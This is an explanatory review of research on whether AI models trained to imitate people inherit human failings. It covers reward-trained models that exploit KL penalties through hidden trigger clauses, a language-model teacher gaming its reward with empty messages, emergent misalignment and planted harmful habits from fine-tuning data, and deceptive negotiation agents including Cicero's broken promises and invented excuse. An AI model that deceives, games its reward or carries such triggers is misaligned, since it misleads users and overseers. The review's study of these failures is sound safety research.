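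The safety case relies on something like the weak form of the bundling claim. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested that the point of imitating humans was to get an optimiser that is "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive", as people are. If a copy inherits people's laziness and modest ambitions because they are in the data, it can inherit their dishonesty for the same reason.

### Copying people only in small pieces

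One way to reduce these risks is to copy less of the person. Christiano's later proposals moved in this direction by having people break a hard question into easier and easier ones, until each is simple enough for a model to learn to answer as a person would. The system then combines the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists related restrictions for AI systems in general. Developers can limit what a system knows, what actions it can take, or how far ahead it plans.

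At the refund desk, one model might find the date of purchase, another might match the case to a clause in the policy, and a third might draft a sentence for the customer. None of them would be trained on enough of the salesperson's behavior to learn how she treats her manager. Training records could also cover most of the situations each model will encounter, and the tasks would offer little opportunity for long plans.

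Imitating a person one step at a time loses some of the competence that made the person worth copying. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen and another participant discussed what such copies would be like. A copy writing a program would resemble a programmer with amnesia, who can read notes and earlier work at each step but can't remember doing any of it. The other participant argued that such a programmer would do worse than a normal one. Cohen noted that a step could be a large chunk of the program, which helps, but larger steps also mean imitating more of the person. At the shop, the system might lose the salesperson's sense of when a regular customer is really upset, because that depends on years of conversations.

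Small tasks also do more to prevent scheming than to prevent lying. A model that drafts only single sentences can still learn a short lie such as "The system won't let me." If a later model learns to imitate the combined system, it is again copying a long, complicated process, and Krueger's worry applies again.

### Predicting people without imitating them

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks and the founder of the research organisation LawZero, argues with his colleagues that AI systems with human-like agency could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies, such as deceiving others to further one's own interests. They also doubt that an imitator would stay at a human level of ability. Even if it had only human goals and ways of thinking, many instances could run in parallel and exchange information far faster than people can. Ordinary moral flaws or an instinct for self-preservation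 could then become a serious danger.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write that pre-training on what humans have produced "plausibly leads to imitating human drives". They think training on human ratings makes this worse, because it rewards replies for their effect on the rater. "Plausibly" seems the right word, because much of the evidence they cite for deception and self-preservation comes from models that had both kinds of training, so it can't show which was responsible.

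Michael Cohen is an author of both of these papers and of the case for imitation. The positions conflict less than they seem to, because a copy with human drives could do great harm without causing extinction, and most of today's models are not pure imitators. The remaining dispute is over how a copy would behave once it had much more power than the people it copied.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called *Scientist AI*, which would explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. It would combine a model of the world that generates theories to explain the data with a machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the data include the 1,000 refund conversations in which agents falsely claimed 300 times that the refund system blocks cash refunds. An imitator learns to tell the lie 30 per cent of the time. A Scientist AI would treat it as a fact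 that the agents wrote those words, and look for an explanation, such as a bonus for store credit. If asked how often agents make the claim, it would answer 30 per cent. If asked whether the claim is true, it should recognise the lie instead of repeating it, and answer that the claim is very unlikely to be true.

The predictor should also gain nothing from the effects of its predictions. An election forecast can influence voters and so help make itself true. If training rewarded forecasts that came true in this way, it could produce a system that steers events. The 2026 paper therefore proposes never training the model on the results of its own deployed predictions. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or couldn't affect anything.

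Such a predictor could help scientists or check the actions of a less trustworthy AI. Before that AI sent an email or moved money, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The proposal is still unproven in practice. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the 2026 paper's arguments for accuracy and safety both assume that the predictor comes close to ideal probabilities. The software around the predictor could also undo the benefit. If a program uses the predictor to generate what the best salesperson would write next and sends that text to the customer, the predictor becomes an imitator again, and the check for harm has to catch the salesperson's pressure tactics.

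### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Developers often train a model to imitate people and then train it for reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The penalty is usually the KL divergence from the imitator, averaged over what the new model does, so the penalty is large when the model often does something that the imitator almost never does. Developers hope to get the benefits of reward while keeping the safety expected of an imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this can fail.

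Part of the problem is that the penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the person. Suppose the shop's agents never invent a fee, but the imitator does so with probability 0.001. The imitation is still good, because this raises the cloning loss by only about 0.001 per decision. A reward-trained model that also invents fees with probability 0.001 incurs no penalty for it. If the model invents a fee every time, the penalty is log(1/0.001), or about 6.9 per decision. The penalty would be infinite in both cases if it were measured against the agents themselves.

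New situations make the gap more serious. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. For any explanation of how people behave, there is a longer one that adds "until a certain event happens, and after that, do whatever earns the most reward". If the event has never happened, both explanations fit the records equally well, and the learner favours the original only because it is shorter. If the clause adds 20 bits to the program, the longer explanation keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.

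A pure imitator would therefore almost never follow the clause. A reward-trained model, however, can wait for the event and then follow the clause for a total penalty of about 20 bits, no matter how long it continues. This penalty doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved, or directly on the amount of data. More records leave fewer simple events that could serve as a trigger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the penalty extraordinarily slowly. They compare the continued supply of new events to the experience of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

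The explanation with the added clause is much like the "curiously cumbersome" hybrid in the reply to Krueger. The two arguments are consistent because a cumbersome explanation gets very little weight, which protects a pure imitator, but training for reward can exploit that small weight.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy to play a teacher, while the original wrote the student's lines. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

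With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the scoring program counted as neutral and reliably scored at half the maximum. Starting to send empty messages used much of the budget, but continuing used little, because after a few empty lines the original model was also likely to produce more. With a budget of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. An automated judge still rated the original model's teaching better in about 85 per cent of comparisons with the budget-10 teachers and 89 per cent of those with the budget-20 teachers.

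A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that small a share of real teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence. So optimisation found this failure, and the imitator only failed to rule it out. The experiment only partly supports the theory, because the harm was mild, the idealised learner can't be run, and the test didn't show that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple, which the theory also requires.

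Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps several plausible explanations of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Whatever probability is left over becomes the chance of asking a person. Here is an invented case with three explanations of how the shop's agents handle a complaint:

| | Refund in cash | Offer store credit | Delete the complaint | Ask for help |
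|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Explanation B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | – |
| Explanation C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| Ordinary imitator (equal weights) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The ordinary imitator gives deletion a 10 per cent chance, which reward training can increase. The cautious imitator rules deletion out because one of the plausible explanations on its list does. As long as the true explanation stays on that list, a reward-trained model kept close to the cautious imitator is at least as close to the real agents as it is to that imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved that such an imitator limits the chance of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and that its requests for help quickly become rarer.

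Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the method could limit superhuman performance. The method also protects only against actions the demonstrators would not take. If the agents lie to 30 per cent of customers who ask for cash, every accurate explanation of their behaviour includes those lies, so the cautious imitator will lie too.

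## The theory that training data selects a character

A model that learns from refund replies to lie to customers may or may not also lie to its manager. One theory is that this depends on what sort of person would have written the replies. Someone who lies to customers for convenience is probably more willing than most people to lie to a manager. A model that has learned this about people may generalize from lying to customers to lying in other situations.

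### From many authors to one Assistant

Predicting a text is easier for a model that represents the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a *base model*, one that has had only pre-training. Given a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model wrote an ending in which David gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. A persona can behave differently in different situations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as the person and the situation together predict the behaviour.

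Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text can come to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described the model as a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbots as playing a character, with each turn of the conversation narrowing down which character it might be.

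Marks and colleagues named this theory the *persona selection model* and collected the evidence for it, though they don't claim the idea is original. According to the theory, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training, which covers all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then refines one of them, called the Assistant. Developers can get a crude Assistant from a base model without further training by formatting a request as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and letting the model write the next line. In the theory, post-training changes the Assistant's traits, but the model continues to simulate a character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, places these changes "roughly within the space of existing personas".

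The theory predicts that training on any prompt and reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model's training text contains three kinds of programmer, and developers then fine-tune the model on replies that contain code with a security hole but don't mention it. For each reply, the rule multiplies each programmer's probability by the chance that this programmer would write such a reply, then rescales the results to add up to one. All the numbers here are invented.

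| | Honest expert | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance of writing undisclosed insecure code | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two | 0.0097 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| Probability after one example | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Probability after two examples | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

At first, the honest expert is a much more likely author than the malicious programmer. But an honest expert rarely writes such code, so two examples are enough to make the malicious programmer the most likely author.

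The change also affects behaviour that the examples did not include. If the honest expert would deceive a customer 1 per cent of the time, the careless programmer 5 per cent and the malicious one 50 per cent, the average rate of deception rises from 1.6 per cent before training to 34 per cent after two examples.

Suppose the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security. All three programmers would comply, so each one's probability is multiplied by the same number and their relative probabilities stay the same. Marks and colleagues use this to explain *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour doesn't spread. Anthropic compares the difference this request makes to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

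A real network doesn't follow this arithmetic closely. In the arithmetic, each further example doubles the odds of malice over carelessness, so a few thousand would make malice practically certain. Yet models fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code still answer most unrelated questions normally. One possible reason is that the list of characters is too short. It could include a programmer who sabotages code but is otherwise decent, and no amount of insecure code would distinguish that programmer from a thoroughly malicious one. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning purely as updating on evidence.

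### Which traits travel together

The same reasoning gives a rule for the bundling claim. Let a be the rate at which a character shows the behaviour in the training example, and b the rate at which it shows some other behaviour. If the two are independent for any one character, a single example changes the average rate of the other behaviour by

Cov(a, b) / mean(a)

where the average and the covariance run over all the characters, weighted by their probabilities before training. The covariance is positive when characters who do more of one thing also do more of the other. In the example it is about 0.0031 and the mean of a is 0.0217, so one piece of insecure code raises the rate of deceiving customers by about 14 percentage points. A behaviour unrelated to insecure coding would not change, and one that is rarer among bad coders would become less common.

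On this theory, a model acquires traits together when they occur together in the characters it has learned. This supports the weak form of the bundling claim wherever people with a skill also tend to have the failing. But training selects a character based on the whole reply, and the skill is only part of it. Even if most skilled persuaders in the pre-training text were manipulators, a manipulator would be unlikely to write a sales pitch that openly admits the product's faults, so training on such pitches should select honest persuaders.

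The strong form should therefore be false whenever the model knows a character that has the skill but not the failing, and the training examples can single that character out. If no such character exists, developers can write one. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, especially to teach traits that few human characters have, such as comfort with being switched off.

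Small choices of wording also matter on this theory. An assistant that has to keep its instructions secret can say that it can't share them or falsely deny knowing them. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give the false denial will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. By the same logic, a refund model that learns to write "our policy doesn't allow it", where that is true, should be more honest elsewhere than one that learns to falsely blame the system.

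*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could give it values that nobody intended.

### Spread without a character

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this kind of explanation the inference account and contrasts it with an *accumulation account* that involves no character. A network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Training on insecure code changes the parameters that help it produce insecure code, and some of those also affect how it gives medical advice or talks about politics. These side effects add up over many training steps.

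In symbols, if a small training step changes the parameters by Δθ, it changes the score M of some unrelated behaviour by about

∇M · Δθ

Training's effect on a behaviour can be computed by multiplying each parameter's change by how strongly the behaviour depends on that parameter, then adding up the results. The inference and accumulation accounts are both consistent with this calculation, but they differ on why the sum should favour harmful behaviour across so many subjects. On the inference account, some of the parameters represent what kind of author is writing, which affects everything the model writes. The accumulation account is that the tasks just happen to share parameters.

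Side effects of this kind certainly occur. Learning about invented cities made Kaplan and colleagues' model worse on real ones, and a change of character would not explain that. The question is whether side effects are enough to explain broad misconduct. Nadaf identifies three points on which the accounts differ, and the worked example suggests a fourth.

| Test | If training selects a character | If side effects accumulate |
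|---|---|---|
| Look for a link between the narrow task and unrelated harm before training starts | The link already exists | The link forms during training |
| Block the model's internal representation of character during training | Broad harm does not develop | Broad harm develops by other routes |
| Spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects | More broad harm, because misconduct in several fields is stronger evidence about the author | No more than the separate effects combined |
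| Have the user ask for the bad output | Little broad harm | Much the same harm, because the output is the same |

Nadaf ran the first three tests on a single model with 14 billion parameters and concludes that they favour the inference account. The third result is the least secure. Bad data spread over four subjects had more effect than the separate effects combined on the measure Nadaf had chosen in advance, but less on a closely related one, and it did not clearly change how often the model's written answers were harmful. Harmless data also moved the main measure almost as far as bad data did (115 units against 128). Nadaf accepts that accumulation explains this general drift and that the change of character adds a small amount to it.

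The fourth test has given mixed results. In the experiment that first revealed emergent misalignment, presenting the insecure code as teaching material largely prevented the harm from spreading. The same framing did not have this effect on the free-form answers in Nadaf's own training runs.

The training text also provides evidence for the inference account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced internal features that control emergent misalignment to web pages about villains and domination.

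### What the simple picture leaves out

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful examples gave more harmful replies to prompts that were closer to those examples. If fine-tuning had replaced the Assistant with a generally evil character, that character should have misbehaved in all sorts of conversations. Before the harmful training, the researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful examples in the model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the replies after training. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the rate of harmful answers.

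For comparison, Li and colleagues told untrained versions of four models to act evil. The correlation between distance and harm was near zero on average (−0.08), but it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona.

This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against the idea that training selects a character, since people also behave worse in some situations than in others. However, with enough freedom to choose the character, a supporter could use that defence to explain almost any pattern of harm after the fact.

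The worked example has the same weakness. Many amateurs write insecure code without meaning any harm. If careless programmers were 29 times as common as malicious ones instead of twice as common, with starting probabilities of 0.029 and 0.001, two examples of insecure code would leave a probability of 0.85 on the careless programmer and 0.12 on the malicious one. The theory would then predict a sloppy assistant. More examples would eventually favour the malicious programmer, but only if malicious programmers write such code more often than careless ones. Marks and colleagues don't measure how common each kind of programmer is in the pre-training text or how often each writes insecure code. A fairer test would fix the characters and their habits before anyone saw the results.

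*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different problem: training can create combinations of traits that no familiar character has. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something, and in the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows. They also ran the experiment with the animals swapped. In ordinary chats afterwards, the model showed the helpful character's quirk about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 per cent.

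The stories describe other people, so they are not direct evidence about the Assistant, and helpfulness has no natural connection with bees. *Story Imprinting* therefore explains the result as pattern matching between internal states. The model learns to produce a behaviour when it is in a certain internal state, and it then produces that behaviour in chats that put it in a similar state. The more a character resembles the Assistant, the more easily the character's habits transfer.

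The habit can be harmful, which matters for the bundling claim. In another experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful adviser who began giving subtly dangerous advice after being insulted. The model fine-tuned on these stories did the same in 16 per cent of chats in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model can therefore learn a failing as part of a helpful character, even if helpful people seldom have it, as long as a few texts show the two together.

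In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 per cent, so some of the increase comes from fine-tuning in general. Costa and Vicente think that a model can shift towards darker characters and lose distinctions between characters at the same time. To the extent that it loses those distinctions, its misconduct need not resemble that of any recognisable person.

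### Whether the character explains everything

Even if training selects a character, something else could also influence what the model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is and discuss several reasons for doubt.

One objection to the theory is that language models make mistakes no person would make. A model that is good at advanced mathematics may say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limited ability to portray the character, much as a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who believes it too. On this view, the mistakes reveal little about the character itself. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost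 any inhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal. If limited ability is the cause, such mistakes should become rarer as models improve.

A more serious possibility is that the network has goals of its own. A popular image shows it as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system, which runs characters but has no goals of its own. In intermediate views, a second character might play the Assistant like an actor and sometimes distort the part, or the model might be telling a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupted.

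An experiment by Marks and colleagues is relevant here but inconclusive. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless problem about dice (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model completed the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variations it usually favoured the task that Claude prefers, while its base model was close to even.

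The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or post-training may have taught the model to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

Post-training might also produce a mechanism that switches between characters. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who has knowledge up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, the system as a whole would deceive the user even though Bob would be telling the truth.

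A refund model rewarded for keeping payouts low could do the same thing. It might normally write as an experienced agent but switch to a new recruit, who has never heard of cash refunds, whenever a customer asks for one. Optimisation would have produced this failure even though every sentence came from an honest character, so a developer who checked only whether each character was honest would miss it.

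A last doubt is that the theory may hold less well as models get more reinforcement learning. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human from a random start, without copying human games, so a system can pursue goals without imitating a person. Marks and colleagues expect language models to rely on characters anyway, because pre-training has already supplied them and post-training mostly rewards things that a helpful person might say. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses instead of starting again. But more reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to learn something new, and some future jobs, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings, have little in common with anything a human character does.

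Evidence on how much post-training can teach is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Their intuition, which they did not measure, is that their theory became no less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

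## One task, learned by copying people or by reward

The best test of whether a model's failings come from copying people is a task that developers have taught once by imitation and once by reward. Chess provides the cleanest comparisons, because a computer can grade every move and websites have recorded huge numbers of games between people of known strength. Bargaining games add language, which gives models an opportunity to deceive.

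### Chess players copied move by move

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess programs that predict the move a person would play. Maia uses the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but was trained on human games. There are nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, where the average rating was about 1525. Each version learned from 12 million games to predict the next move, good or bad. Chess programs normally search through possible continuations before they move, but Maia doesn't, because searching made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

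The researchers compared Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine, and with Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. They measured how often each program chose the move the human had played.

| Program | What it learned from | Best match with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Players rated 1100–1199 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1900 | Players rated 1900–1999 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Games against itself | 46.0% |
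| Stockfish, deepest search tested | Rules written by experts, plus search | 41.1% |

Each Maia predicted moves most accurately for players near the level it had copied. Weakening the engines didn't have this effect. A weak early version of Leela matched human moves at most 26 per cent of the time, and the version of Stockfish that searched deepest was better than the other versions at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players. A program can therefore play as badly as a person without making that person's mistakes. Maia predicted human blunders better than Leela did, which means many of its errors are inherited from the players it copied.

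Maia also picked up some human preferences. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia favoured captures and checks, as people do, and made fewer moves on the flanks than Leela. But it was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards, although people often overlook such moves.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia's successor, Maia-3, which matches 57.1 per cent of human moves on a test where the original Maia matches 51.6 per cent. GPT-3.5, a general language model with an extremely broad imitation target, also beat the original Maia at this narrow task, with 53.7 per cent. However, it was about two thousand times larger and could see the earlier moves of the game, which Maia could not in that comparison.

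A still newer model takes the players' clocks into account. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that it beats Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when the player is almost out of time. Scrambling the clock information removed most of the larger gain. Some human errors depend on circumstances, and a copy can reproduce them at the right moments only if its data include those circumstances. (The comparison flatters the newer model somewhat, because Maia-3's makers had left positions with little time remaining out of its training data.)

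### When the copy plays better than the players

A model trained to copy weak players can play better than they do. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the version of Maia trained to copy players rated about 1100 had reached a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which removes many errors peculiar to individual players. Other causes may have contributed, such as the absence of panic when time runs short.

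Zhang and colleagues tested this cancellation more directly in 2024. They trained three small language models on text records of Lichess games, without giving them a board or the rules. The first model's data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300, and the third's up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish set to three strengths. With the temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their data. They did not do so when they sampled moves in proportion to the learned probabilities.

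Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often do reasonably well until they make one serious blunder.

The third model did not outplay the best players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the higher-rated datasets. On this account, shared weaknesses hold 1500-rated players back, and a vote among them can't remove those weaknesses.

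A model may also copy a mistake even when it has the information to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which it blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move at a higher one. They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers, to look for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece was under threat. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating.

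Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move, making a separate version for each kind of board feature. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14 to 83 per cent. The share still reached 80 per cent when the new layer was trained only on internal states from the highest rating setting. The network set to play like a beginner still represents the threat to its queen, but it leaves the queen there because a beginner would.

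This is evidence against the strong form of the bundling claim, at least in chess, because the researchers removed most of the copied mistakes while keeping the skill. But they had the correct move for every training position, and nobody has an equivalent of a chess engine to determine which sentence an honest salesperson should have written. They also chose positions that the network could already solve at its highest setting. Each new layer helped mainly with its own kind of position and often did worse than the original on the others.

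### Programs that learned without human games

Leela starts with random moves and improves by playing itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million such games are enough to make it superhuman. Each Maia trained on the same number of human games. Part of Leela's advantage comes from searching ahead, but its training also rewards winning, so a common human mistake survives only if it doesn't make Leela lose games.

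Monroe and colleagues used one network design for both Maia-3, which learned from human games, and a larger network, which learned from games that Leela had played against itself. Leela was more than 100 rating points stronger with this larger network than with an older one of similar size. Versions of Leela that used the new design won three computer chess tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

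The second network also learned by imitation, copying the moves and results of Leela, a program that had trained for reward. Imitation therefore does not by itself produce human mistakes. The habits a network learns depend on whom it copies, and Leela's games don't contain a beginner's habits.

Self-play has its own weaknesses. KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the strategy and win without a computer's help. Further training against the attack did not remove the weakness, and the same opponents could beat other superhuman Go programs without additional training.

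KataGo most likely kept this weakness because its games against itself seldom reached positions where the weakness would have made it lose. Reward training removes mistakes only where they affect the score during training. The weakness was not inherited or caused by a copying error, and it did not come from optimising for reward, since the blunders earned none.

Models that imitate people also have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a player could run a superhuman engine against a model of a future opponent to find flaws in that opponent's game.

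### Haggling over books, hats and balls

None of these board-game programs can lie, because they can only make moves. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of the two kinds of training in a game that uses language. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The items are worth 10 points in total to each player, and each sees only their own values for them. The players chat, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

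The researchers collected 5,808 such conversations between paid volunteers online and trained a small network to imitate them. They then tried two ways of making it pursue points. With reinforcement learning, the network bargained with a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from its own score. With planning, the agent drafted 10 candidates before each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

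| Agent | Agent's points against people | Person's points | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training with planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The imitator gave in too easily. People bargaining with one another averaged 6.0 points, so it had not simply inherited this tendency from them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it happens because there are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to word a counter-offer, which makes any particular counter-offer less probable than "deal". If so, this is a copying error, and picking more probable messages makes it worse.

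The model trained by reward, using planning, beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2. It also outscored its human partners, but its own average against people was no higher than the imitator's because so many of them walked away. It tended to repeat the same demand, which had worked on the imitator it practised with. It also frustrated people by sometimes beginning a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then making a different offer. In the human conversations, these words usually came at the end, so the simulated partner probably stopped arguing when they appeared.

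The agents also appeared to deceive. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item it didn't value, then later gave up the item as a supposed concession. They describe the people in the data as generally honest and conclude that the agents learned to deceive by trying to achieve their goals. The planning method could produce this behavior because even a model that imitates honest people occasionally generates a misleading message. If one is among 10 candidates and leads to a better simulated deal, the planner sends it.

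The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the feints occurred, or whether the imitation-only agent and the human players also made them. In their printed example, the agent values only the two hats. It offers the ball in exchange for everything else, then settles for the hats and lets the other player have the books. That looks like a feint, but the agent might just have opened by asking for nearly everything.

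Still, the experiment has an advantage over most later ones because the network had no pre-training on internet text, so its tactics can't have come from novels or sales manuals. More recent bargaining agents, such as those in *EvoEmo*, start from large language models trained on both.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation and reward in a much more complicated game. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. The program, Cicero, played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told which games included an AI. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

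Self-play alone would not have been enough. An earlier program trained that way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but it did poorly with several human players because it had learned conventions that they didn't share. Cicero therefore started from a model of what people do. Suppose people choose action a with probability τ(a), and Q(a) is the estimated value of that action. Cicero's planning method repeatedly predicts that a player will choose actions in proportion to

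τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where λ controls how closely the prediction follows human habits. For example, suppose people honour an alliance 90 per cent of the time and betray it 10 per cent, and betrayal is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives betrayal a probability of 23 per cent. With λ = 0.02, the probability is 94 per cent. Meta, the company that built Cicero, explains in Meta's own plain-language account that this method predicts people better than imitation alone.

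For its own final move, Cicero used a λ of only 0.003 and picked the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log τ(a). In the same example, it would betray its ally whenever doing so raised Q by more than about 0.007. Its moves were therefore much less tied to human habits than its predictions of other players were.

Cicero's messages came from a language model trained to imitate almost 13 million messages between human players. To keep it from copying their lies, the researchers labelled each training message with the moves that an honest sender would probably make. The labels came from a model trained only on exchanges that an automatic lie detector had classified as truthful. During play, the planner gave the language model Cicero's intended moves, and the language model wrote the kind of message that had accompanied such moves in training. Before any filtering, experts judged 93 per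 cent of the messages consistent with the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to.

Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive AI systems. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea. It then assured England that it would help defend that area, and afterwards told Germany that England suspected nothing. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They also report that after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

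Cicero's design made such behaviour possible in several ways. The planner revised Cicero's intentions after every message, so Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and then break it when the plan changed. The planner chose Cicero's moves for the current turn, but a model that imitated people, including people who break promises, predicted its moves for later turns. A filter also blocked messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's intended move, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack, so Cicero could mislead by omission even if every message it sent was true.

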